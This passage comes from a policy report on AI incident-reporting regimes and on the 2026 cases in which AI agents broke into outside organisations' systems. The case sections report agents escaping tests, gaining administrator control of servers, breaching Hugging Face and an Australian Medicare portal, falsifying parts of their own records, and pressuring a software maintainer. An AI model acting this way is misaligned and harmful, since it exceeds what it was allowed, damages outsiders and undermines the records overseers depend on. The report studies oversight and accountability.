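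The company may withhold or delay the public report for security, legal or investigative reasons. Lawyers could probably find a legal reason not to publish almost any account of a break-in, so how much the company publishes depends largely on who decides whether the reason is good enough.

Independent researchers could take part in SAFE, and government agencies could attend as observers without control. Most outsiders, though, would benefit mainly because the operator would have to contact them. If an agent broke into the library's records and its operator was a member, the operator would have to call the librarian, so she would not have to work out whom to call.

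### Confidentiality without a waiver

TinyFish, a technology company's newsletter, objects that SAFE copies aviation reporting but lacks the legal immunity that makes pilots willing to report. It quotes the draft: "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights." Axios also reports that companies would get no formal safe harbour for what they disclose. A member that reported promptly could therefore still face a fine or a lawsuit, and the records it preserved for SAFE could become evidence against it.

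The criticism is correct on this point, but the alliance could not have solved the problem by itself. The aviation regulator can waive a pilot's penalty because the regulator is the one that imposes it. An industry alliance has no power over regulators' fines or an injured company's claims. A legislature would have to provide the protection, or each regulator would have to offer it for its own penalties.

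Even an exact copy of the aviation waiver would leave the most serious cases unprotected, because the waiver excludes crimes and accidents. NASA tells people not to use its system for flight accidents, although the Linux Foundation describes it as designed to analyse and respond to them. A waiver on the aviation model might encourage members to report near misses. It would probably not cover an agent that breaks into another company's server and takes its data, because that is much closer to an accident or a crime than to straying from an assigned altitude.

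Another comparison with aviation is confused in the same way. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that SAFE was modelled on NASA's system. He compared the software that runs an AI agent to an aircraft's flight recorder, because the software can monitor everything the agent does. But NASA's analysts work mainly from what pilots and others write, while accident investigators use flight recorders. SAFE would ask companies for both candid, confidential reports and the detailed records of an accident investigation, and those records could be very useful to a plaintiff.

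SAFE's confidentiality is also more limited than NASA's. NASA destroys its original reports, whereas a SAFE member would tell the affected organisation, keep the evidence and, in many cases, publish an account within a month. Disclosure is better for the injured party and the public than permanent secrecy, but it gives a company less reason to volunteer anything embarrassing.

Supporters expect companies to take part anyway, because security specialists already share information about attacks. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because Nvidia helped write the proposal and it is easy for companies to welcome a draft that doesn't yet bind them. Companies also have more practice sharing information about attacks on them than admitting what their own agents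 did to others.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, argues in an issue brief that information sharing depends heavily on trust and quickly loses its value if participants fear exposure. It also warns against confusing continual knowledge exchange with other mechanisms, such as reports triggered by a particular event. SAFE appears to involve both, since members would have to report certain events on a schedule, but the exchange would work well only if they shared more than the required minimum.

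A reader of CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* wrote in a comment that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft without waiting for its pilot to report, but the public often learns what an AI agent did only when the company decides to disclose it. Danish controllers had immunity and a likely witness, while a SAFE member might have neither. Gabriel Accascina, who wrote the article, called this a very good point and replied that SAFE would at least provide a common system of record where none exists.

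Outsiders could supply some of the missing pressure on members to report. If hosting companies, researchers and victims regularly reported what they saw to SAFE, a member would have to assume that SAFE might hear of an incident from someone else. The member would then look better if it had reported first. For this to work, SAFE would need to accept reports from people who do not know whose agent they have seen, and later match those reports with a member's account of the incident.

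### Who would run SAFE, and who has joined

Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, once reported himself to NASA. Another transmission had drowned out part of a controller's message, so he thought he had permission to enter a busy airspace when the controller had told him to stay out. He used NASA's system because it belonged to a public body with no power to punish him and no commercial interest in the outcome. SAFE has no such body. Its proposers promise independent governance in which no single company or part of the industry controls the findings, but the participating organisations would still have a central role in it.

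He wants public institutions to help define what counts as an incident, but he does not want governments to run SAFE or read its confidential reports. SAFE should publish its lessons by default, with only narrow and temporary exceptions, and the company whose system failed should not be the only judge of whether publication is safe. These conditions matter more for AI than in a closed profession because people outside any alliance also build and run agents and need the lessons.

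SAFE was still a proposal in early September 2026, when the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* listed it as open for comment. *What Is SAFE?*, an explainer from the security company Secure.com, noted in August that SAFE had no launch date and no way to file a report. It is unclear whether members have adopted any of it since early September.

Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reported on 9 October that more than 100 companies had joined the alliance and that, according to Nvidia's Mark Weatherford, the Linux Foundation was vetting hundreds more. When asked whether rivals would share information, Weatherford said that success depended on the participants and conceded that market pressures would always make some companies wonder whether sharing was in their interest.

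Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic are not members. OpenAI and Google signed an open letter that led to the alliance, so they are not necessarily hostile to it. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from their tests and broken into other companies' systems, but SAFE as proposed would not require either developer to report another such case.

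## Which reports about AI reach a government, and what follows?

Anyone can report a serious AI incident to the state of California or complain to regulators in the European Union, and New York's law provides for a channel like California's from 2027. The two American channels cover only extreme events, and officials do not have to read what the public sends them. No channel guarantees the accountable party a warning instead of a penalty, although European regulators may choose to give a warning.

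### California and New York

California's law on the most powerful AI models, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) (SB 53), took effect in January 2026. It requires the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to take reports of "critical safety incidents" from developers and members of the public. The reporter gives the date, a short description, why the event qualifies, and whether it arose from a developer's internal use of a model. Cal OES's web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal where both groups can submit reports confidentially.

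The hard part for an outsider is explaining why the event qualifies. The law covers only frontier models, which are those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and only four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or changes or copies them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
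- A loss of control over a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Suppose an agent breaks into a company's server and copies customer records, but nobody is hurt and the damage stays far below $1 billion. The first three categories would not apply. The fourth might if the agent had also deceived its developer, but the hacked company would have little way of knowing that. The agent that probed the library's closed pages for three nights falls far short of qualifying.

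The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. It can pass either kind to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering trade secrets and security. People can't obtain the reports through public records requests, and CalMatters (2025), a Californian news organisation, notes that even legislators may receive redacted versions. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary without names. The law doesn't require it to tell members of the public what came of their reports, whereas Danish air traffic investigators answered every reporter twice.

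Under SB 53, a developer of frontier models has 15 days from discovering a critical incident to report it, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If a developer with annual revenue above $500 million fails to report, the state's attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million. Smaller developers have the same duty, but the law sets no penalty if they ignore it.

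That penalty is for failing to report an incident, not for the incident itself. But SB 53 gives no immunity for what a report reveals. A large developer that breaks its own published safety framework also risks a $1 million penalty, and its incident report might be good evidence of the violation.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same four categories of incident as California's law and likewise doesn't require officials to read the public's reports. Developers must report to New York within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that an incident has occurred, whereas California gives them 15 days. Repeat violations in New York can cost $3 million each. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and must consider sending them to the attorney general. Enforcement begins in January 2027, according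 to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

Both laws also require a developer releasing a new frontier model to publish a way for people to contact it, which may help outsiders more than the official forms. An outsider who knows which model she is dealing with can use it to report an event of any size, although the developer doesn't have to answer. In New York, large developers must also give the state the names of three people who will handle official inquiries.

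California, unlike New York, protects some whistleblowers in the same law. If an employee who assesses or manages the risk of critical incidents tells the attorney general or a federal authority about a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53, the frontier developer she works for may not punish her for it. If she sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also let these employees report internally and anonymously, and must update them every month on the investigation.

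### Serious incidents in the European Union

The European Union (EU) relies mainly on companies to report their own incidents. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a "high-risk" AI system to report serious incidents to the national authorities that enforce product safety rules. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. High-risk systems include many used in recruitment, policing and critical infrastructure.

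The Act's definition of a serious incident is much broader than California's. It includes a single death, serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment, and a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers normally have 15 days to report an incident, but only 10 after a death and two after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They must then investigate, and they must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could spoil the evidence. The authorities have seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures.

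*EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), by the law firm Freshfields, reports that draft European Commission guidance passes the duty to report from the provider to the operator if the provider does not answer the operator within 24 hours. According to the guidance itself (European Commission, 2025), reporting should give authorities early warning, make providers take responsibility, allow prompt correction and build public trust. The World Health Organization considered goals like these difficult to combine in one system.

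It is hard to tell when Article 73 begins to apply. Under the text of the law, it has applied since 2 August 2026, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, postpones only three sections, and Article 73 is not in any of them. But Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, gives later dates of 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them and 2 August 2028 for those that are part of regulated products such as lifts.

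The bank is probably right in practice. The rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections, so until they apply it is hard to see which company would have to report. Even then, systems already on the market will stay exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

A separate duty already covers the most powerful general-purpose models. Under Article 55 of the Act, their developers must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, explains that the code commits them to tracking and documenting relevant information throughout a model's life. This duty probably matters more than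 Article 73 for AI agents, since many run on such models and few do work that the Act classes as high-risk.

### Complaints, alerts and insiders

In the EU, Article 85 of the AI Act allows any person or organisation to complain to a national authority if they have grounds to think that someone has broken the Act. Its starting date is 2 August 2026, which the 2026 amendments did not change. The authority has to take complaints into account in its work, but Article 85 doesn't entitle the complainant to an investigation or a decision.

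A complaint also has to concern a breach of the Act, and nobody can breach the postponed rules on high-risk systems until December 2027. The librarian would have trouble showing a breach, because trying to get into a library's staff pages is not obviously a violation of the AI Act, though it may well be a crime under other laws.

Some complaints will go to the AI Office instead of a national authority. The amendments made the Office solely responsible for most AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, and for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. After a complaint, it can order a company to explain its system or preserve records, even before it opens a formal investigation. National authorities can also ask the Office to look into a case, and it must tell them within four months whether it will act. They have to name the provider or the operator in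 their request, so they can't make one if neither is known.

The amendments also give regulators several lenient options. National penalty rules may include warnings. The AI Office can accept a company's promise to comply, make it legally binding, and close the case without a fine. If the company breaks the promise, the AI Office can reopen the case and fine it. This works much like a warning letter, except that the AI Office has to publish the decision with the company's name. The AI Office doesn't have to start this way, and can instead fine a company up to the Act's general ceiling. For all but smaller firms, that ceiling is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also charge a company that ignores its orders up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day of delay.

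A scientific panel of independent experts has a more direct route to the AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel can send it a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The alert must give reasons and identify a contact at the developer. The AI Office then decides whether to use its powers. Members of the public can't file these alerts, but researchers are free to bring evidence to a panel member.

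People who work for AI developers, or have other professional ties to them, can use the AI Office's whistleblower tool in any official EU language. EU Reporter's *Commission launches whistleblower tool for AI Act* describes an encrypted system that lets them track their report and answer follow-up questions anonymously. When the tool opened, its users had no specific legal protection against retaliation. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* said that protection would start in August 2026, and the amendments did not postpone it.

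China's internet regulator opened a complaint channel in June 2026. The country's 2023 rules on generative AI had already given users a right to complain to the authorities. Where no other law sets a penalty, those rules provide for a warning, public criticism or an order to correct the fault, and for suspension of the service if the company refuses. On paper, this is closer to a warning-first policy than anything in the American laws, but the regulator can still use harsher laws where they apply.

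### Outsiders whom companies let in

An outside evaluator with access to a developer's models and staff could notice problems that no member of the public would see. In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting such evaluators, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. Because these pledges create no legal duty, the contract determines whom an evaluator may tell about a dangerous finding and how freely the company can end the arrangement.

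Californian law gives outside evaluators little help. SB 53 bars developers from silencing certain employees, but *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the research organisation Institute for Law & AI, points out that it does not protect outside evaluators from retaliation, whether they make a report themselves or take part in a government investigation. An evaluator could fill in the state's public form, but the form covers only critical incidents, so a dangerous tendency that had not yet led to one would not qualify. The developer could also respond to a report by cancelling the evaluator's contract.

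EU law offers broader protection. Its general whistleblower directive covers contractors and people who work for a company's suppliers, and a confidentiality clause can't remove their protection. An evaluator who reported a breach of the AI Act to the AI Office would be much better protected than one who reported the same facts to California's state government.

The auditors in the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which six technology companies signed with President Trump, face a similar difficulty. Because the accord is voluntary and no law backs the auditors, they may need the company's permission to report an alarming finding to anyone other than its board.

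American law handles this differently for financial auditors. Under Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, an auditor who finds a significant illegal act first tells the company's management and audit committee. If they don't respond adequately and the auditor reports this to the full board, the company has one business day to inform the securities regulator. If it doesn't, the auditor must, and private parties cannot sue the auditor over what that report contains. The company gets a chance to fix the problem, but it cannot keep the finding from the regulator by ignoring it. A similar rule would give AI evaluators a legal right to what they now receive only at the company's discretion.

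Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government, so when its staff find a dangerous capability in a model, the government already has the finding. A developer can hardly prevent this, but it can refuse to provide its next model, because the institute is not a regulator and tests models by agreement. The institute therefore has some reason to stay on good terms with developers, as an evaluator under contract does.

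Contracts could reduce that dependence by listing the findings an evaluator must send to a government, and by guaranteeing the evaluator's fees and access for a fixed period afterwards. They could also require the evaluator to send every finding, so that the company has no say in which ones count as minor.

### Which routes are non-punitive?

None of the official routes is non-punitive in all three senses: protecting the reporter, sparing the accountable party, and sending reports to a body that cannot punish. The table compares them.

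| Route | Who may report | Is the reporter protected? | Is the accountable party spared? | Does the recipient lack power to punish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Providers, sometimes operators | No, companies report themselves | No | No |
| EU, Article 85 | Anyone | Only if whistleblower law covers them | Not by right, but a warning or binding promise is possible | No |
| EU, Article 90 | The scientific panel | Not an issue for official experts | No | No |
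| EU whistleblower tool | People with professional ties to a provider | Yes, by anonymity and by law | No | No |
| California, SB 53 | Developers and the public | Confidential submission, and certain employees have legal protection | No | Yes, but it can pass reports on |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers and the public | Reports stay out of public records | No | Mostly, but it can pass reports on |

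California comes closest to having an independent recipient, because only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. New York's office is a little less independent because it can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a required disclosure statement, though the attorney general handles failures to report incidents. Neither state has anything like the firewall between NASA and the American aviation regulator, because the state offices can forward reports without removing names.

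In aviation, confidentiality mainly protects pilots. The American laws keep incident reports out of public records, which protects members of the public who file them but also protects the developer from embarrassment. An outsider whose complaint has gone unanswered can't look up whether other people reported the same model.

### Should the law punish incidents or silence?

Penalties for incidents may deter carelessness, but they also give companies a reason to keep quiet. Penalising companies for hiding incidents encourages them to report, provided that somebody is likely to find out.

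A simple calculation shows how the two interact. Suppose a developer has discovered an incident. If it becomes known, lawsuits and regulators will cost the developer L. If the developer also hid it, the developer will pay an additional fine of F. Reporting costs L for certain. Silence costs L + F, but only if someone else exposes the incident, which has probability p. Reporting is the cheaper choice when

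p × (L + F) > L, or p > L/(L + F).

If other costs are $3 million, reporting pays under California's maximum fine of $1 million only when the chance of exposure is above 75 percent. Under New York's $3 million maximum for repeat violations, the chance has to be above 50 percent. The EU's maximum for a large company is at least €15 million. Treating euros and dollars as equal, a €15 million fine would make reporting pay once the chance exceeded about 17 percent.

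Protecting companies that report has the same effect as raising the fine. If a law cut the other costs from $3 million to $1 million only for companies that report promptly, a company that stayed silent would still lose $4 million if exposed under California's rules. Reporting would then be cheaper on average if the chance of exposure was above 25 percent. Companies also care about their reputations, and some managers will obey the law without weighing the costs. But the calculation suggests that a $1 million fine, which is at most 0.2 percent of a large frontier developer's annual revenue, won't persuade a reluctant company on its own.

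The main argument for penalties is that without them, a company may say nothing about its worst failures. Outsiders often cannot see what happens inside a developer, so p may be low for the incidents that matter most, such as a model deceiving the staff who monitor it. The low uptake of the voluntary reporting system for American railways supports this worry.

The argument for protection is that people who fear the consequences of a report will write as little as possible, even when they have to report. SB 53 requires a "short and plain statement", which a cautious lawyer can keep very short. LawAI adds that it is unclear what consequences reports under the law will have. A developer cannot know which agencies will receive its report or what they will do with it, whereas a pilot can look up what the aviation waiver covers.

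Denmark's aviation law addressed both arguments by fining people who failed to report and granting immunity to those who reported promptly. The AI laws have adopted the penalty but not the immunity. One reason to be cautious about copying the immunity is that it excluded accidents, while most of what SB 53 covers involves death, injury or enormous damage, for which few people would want to waive penalties. The case for immunity is stronger for near misses, which neither American law requires anyone to report.

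Reports from outsiders raise p, but the rule that officials "may" review them weakens this effect, because a developer has less to fear from reports it suspects nobody reads.

### A federal hub

Some proposals would create a confidential national hub for AI incident reports in the United States. The hub could compare reports about different developers' models and spot shared flaws, which is harder for separate state offices with a few reports each. Companies might also disclose more to the hub if an independent body ran it, as NASA does for aviation.

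The state laws already leave room for such a hub. California and New York can each designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are about as strict as their own, or stricter. A developer can then meet the state's reporting rules by declaring that it will follow the federal standard and doing so. It would still have to send copies of its reports to New York, but not to California. Because a guidance document is enough, Congress would not have to pass a law first. A developer that chose this option and then ignored the guidance would violate state law.

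Under this provision, the states can accept only standards about as strict as their own, so a non-punitive hub would probably not qualify if it were purely voluntary. Guidance alone could not offer much protection either. Federal agencies could agree to waive their own penalties, but only an act of Congress could keep reports out of lawsuits in state courts.

A mixed system might avoid part of this difficulty. Companies would have to report serious incidents or be fined, and anyone could report near misses and flaws under a promise of confidentiality and leniency. *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggested borrowing this combination from European aviation. SB 53 contains a weak version of it. Developers must report critical incidents that involve frontier models and are "encouraged, but not required" to report those that involve less powerful ones. But the encouragement comes without any protection,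 which British air traffic controllers had when they volunteered bad news, so companies have little reason to do the same.

The voluntary half would be more useful to outsiders, because most of what they see will resemble the library's log, with a few nights of suspicious requests, no injury, and no way to tell whether a frontier model was behind them. A hub that applied SB 53's definition of an incident to reports from the public would reject nearly all of them. The hub would do better to accept every report, ask only for what the reporter saw, and let its own analysts decide which developer or agency should hear about it.

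## What happened in 2026 when AI agents entered outsiders' systems?

In 2026, AI agents run by large developers broke into the systems of unrelated organisations. In the two best-documented cases, OpenAI had developed and operated the agents, and took days or weeks to find out what they had done. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, noticed an attack in July but couldn't tell whose agents were responsible. The Australian agency that runs the Medicare statistics portal learned of a June intrusion only from an e-mail in September.

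An operator can be absent in three ways, which call for different remedies:

- The victim does not know who the operator is. Somebody has to trace the agent, or compare the victim's evidence with records that operators hold.
- The operator does not know what its agent did. Somebody has to send it evidence, or it has to search its own records.
- Nobody is watching the agent while it runs. A warning may go unread, so somebody else has to be able to stop the agent.

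These conditions can occur together. On 16 July, Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it, and OpenAI did not know that its agents had attacked anyone. The table gives the main dates, using Australian time for the Medicare case.

| Date in 2026 | Case | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| February | Scott Shambaugh | An agent with an unknown operator publishes an attack on a software maintainer |
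| From April | Anthropic | Models enter three organisations' systems during tests |
| 26 May | Hugging Face | An OpenAI team sees an agent using internet access it should not have |
| 19 June | Medicare portal | An OpenAI agent enters the portal |
| 27 June | Hugging Face | OpenAI staff trace an alert to a security test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | Hugging Face | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal server |
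| 11–13 July | Hugging Face | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face announces an attack by unknown agents |
| 20 July | Hugging Face | The two companies compare evidence and find the connection |
| 21 July | Hugging Face | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Anthropic discloses the three intrusions |
| By 12 August | Medicare portal | OpenAI's security team has recorded the intrusion |
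| 10 September | Medicare portal | OpenAI e-mails the agency, which sees the message the next day |
| 19 September | Medicare portal | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of it |
| 24 September | Medicare portal | The prime minister tells the public |
| September | Google | Google confirms events that took place in May |

### Two companies investigating the same attack

Hugging Face discovered the attack itself, through a pattern in the security alerts that it sorts with a language model, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Staff then asked commercial AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead did the analysis with a freely available model on its own machines. It worked out what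 the agents had done, but not who ran them or which model they used. On 16 July it published its findings and said it had reported the attack to law enforcement.

The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company knew at the time that OpenAI's own AI had carried out the attack.

According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, an alert inside OpenAI on 19 July led its staff to a cybersecurity test. The agents in the test had stored files in an account at another company, which the report does not name, and on 20 July investigators found Hugging Face login credentials among those files. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials because an attacker had taken them. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

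OpenAI (2026) announced its models' role on 21 July. A week later it added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the attack, and that it was notifying the services' owners. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent, but it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

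If a receiving body had passed Hugging Face's evidence to AI developers on 16 July, it might have saved up to four days, because each developer could have searched its records for the stolen credentials and the storage account. It is unclear when Hugging Face first noticed the OpenAI server's name, and the name alone would have been weak evidence, since attackers often work through machines they have broken into. But it is easier to send a confidential request to check records than to make an accusation.

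By then the attack on Hugging Face was over, but OpenAI was still running agents in the same kind of test. On 19 July some of those agents took control of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Stopping the tests earlier might have prevented this.

A warning could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face only if it had reached OpenAI before 11 July. The agents had been using the storage account since 9 July, so the company that hosted it, or the account's owner, might have noticed something odd. Nothing suggests that either did, and they would have had the same trouble working out whom to tell.

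### Warnings that stayed inside OpenAI

OpenAI's own staff had better chances to prevent the attack. On 26 May a team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to the cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic made an internal server unavailable, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the server offline and closed some of the gaps. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

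Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some signals could have triggered an earlier response. The incident managers had not understood that the agents were communicating or why this mattered.

People were therefore watching these agents at least some of the time. They saw parts of the problem but treated them as faults in a test. A complaint from a stranger might have been harder to dismiss, because it would have shown that the agents were affecting people outside the company. Outsiders had grounds to complain as early as 26 May, when agents used other people's leaked Hugging Face credentials to create projects on the site. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. Still, if the credentials' owners had noticed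 and been able to reach OpenAI, the company would have had an outside warning more than six weeks before the attack.

OpenAI was much quicker to report a flaw in another company's software than to tell outsiders what its agent had done to them in the Medicare case. On 6 July, one day after finding that agents had taken over the server, it told JFrog, the software's maker, about the weakness the agents had exploited. Security specialists have decades of practice with such reports, while notifying outsiders about an agent's actions is newer.

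### What outside investigators could examine

After the attack, OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. Two worked for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

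In roughly 7 percent of the evaluated transcripts, the agents falsified part of the record of what they did, though only on a small scale. This makes a victim's logs more useful, because an operator can use them to find what was falsified in its own records.

The investigation did not cover how OpenAI handled the incident, so it cannot explain why staff let the test continue on 27 June. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it.

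METR says it also worried that a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. It says this affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. METR felt this pressure even though it had taken no payment from OpenAI.

METR has since argued that independent researchers should lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. By then, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results.

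### The Medicare portal: 83 days from entry to e-mail

OpenAI had asked the agent in the Australian case to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages, which a minister released on 23 November.

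OpenAI found the intrusion while reviewing past agent runs after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had recorded it by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company e-mailed Services Australia on 10 September, 29 days after that and 83 days after the intrusion. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives the dates of the intrusion and the e-mail as 18 June and 10 September, which are 84 days apart because the first is in American time and the second in Australian time.

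A reporting channel for outsiders could have shortened the first 54 days only if an outsider had noticed something, and Services Australia had not noticed anything. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without his company's e-mail.

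The health institute had the best chance of warning others. Its records may well have contained traces of the failed attempt, as the town library's log did. The agent seems to have moved on to the Medicare portal soon afterwards, so a report would probably have come too late to keep it out. But a report might have led other agencies to check their systems in June.

During the remaining 29 days, OpenAI knew what had happened and whom it had affected. Kwon told the hearing that the company had wanted to understand more facts before speaking to them. He did not mention fear of penalties, though a company has an obvious interest in giving an innocent explanation. If his account is right, a promise of leniency would have made little difference. A deadline would have helped more if OpenAI could send an incomplete report and correct it later. SAFE's draft takes this approach by requiring companies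 to tell an affected organisation as soon as possible.

OpenAI says it will now notify people even when it doesn't fully understand an incident. It also monitors models as they run in training, and shortly before the hearing it told the government of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. This shows that a company can report an intrusion within days, but one prompt notice sent under national attention doesn't show that the practice will last.

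### What happened to the e-mail

OpenAI was the accountable party, but it sent its e-mail to an address where members of the public report security problems, and described what it had found as a "security vulnerability". The agency handled the message like any other tip. Staff found it in a daily check of the inbox almost 36 hours later and began to verify it after the weekend. On 15 September they confirmed the weakness, rated the incident's impact as low, informed Australia's signals intelligence agency and took the portal offline.

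Kwon said his colleagues had seen the matter as technical and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. They had other ways to reach the government. Australia's deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the formal notice, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a copy of a news report on the aggregator HeadTopics.

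A dedicated receiving body could have helped most here. Its staff would have recognised that a company was reporting its own agent inside a government system, which is more urgent than an ordinary report of a flaw. They could have alerted other agencies the same day. OpenAI's agents had entered at least four Australian government websites, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026). Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the Medicare portal incident until nine days after the e-mail. When a minister's adviser asked whether anyone had involved the institute, the agency's security chief replied that he could get back to it the following week.

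The victim also had reasons for secrecy. On 18 September the security chief planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach unless both sides consented. Services Australia needed time to make repairs, and ministers' staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. But other agencies with similar old systems cannot protect themselves against a weakness they haven't heard about. A receiving body could have warned them without naming the portal, as NASA does when it alerts airports to a hazard.

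### From discretion to duty

OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that they could currently choose whether to notify anyone, and that they would welcome a law requiring them to report such breaches, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies generally decide how, when and what to report after such incidents.

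On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident and promised to make reporting compulsory. The recommendation itself was only to "consider" mandatory reporting within a fixed time, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Ministers also proposed a regulator that could impose significant penalties on frontier AI companies, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

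HeadTopics reports that companies which report in time can expect some protection from penalties. If parliament agrees, Australia would combine a duty to report with some leniency for those who do, bringing it closer to Denmark's aviation law than California or New York has come. But the government will also consider making it a criminal offence to fail to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system, so the value of the protection depends largely on whether it covers criminal charges.

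According to HeadTopics, Australia's federal police did not open an investigation into OpenAI because nobody had formally reported a crime. Hugging Face did go to law enforcement, but it did not know who the attacker was at the time. Police involvement can therefore depend on how much the victim knows when it decides whom to tell.

A reporting law would have applied to OpenAI from August, when it learned of the intrusion. The law could not have helped in June because neither OpenAI nor Services Australia knew about the intrusion then.

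### What Hugging Face's announcement set off

Hugging Face's announcement also helped many other organisations. After OpenAI recognised its own agents in that attack, it searched for other cases and found the Australian ones. By early October it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents. The search covered about 50 petabytes of data, and OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on it. A smaller operator could not afford that, so it would depend more on victims to tell it where to look.

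Other developers also had incidents. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic's head of safeguards told the Australian hearing that the company had since reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breaches of Australian government sites. In September, Google confirmed incidents that had taken place in May.

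The public therefore waited three to four months to find out in both cases, although the companies may have told the victims sooner. If one of the victims had noticed an intrusion in April or May and reported it to a receiving body that passed the report to every large developer, the searches might have begun before the attack on Hugging Face.

The operator can also be a public body. During a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, an agent pressured the maintainer of an open-source software project. The institute could presumably have stopped the test. A reporting channel would have helped if it had passed the maintainer's complaint to the institute while the test was still running, even if the maintainer did not know who was running the agent.

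### Scott Shambaugh and the unknown operator

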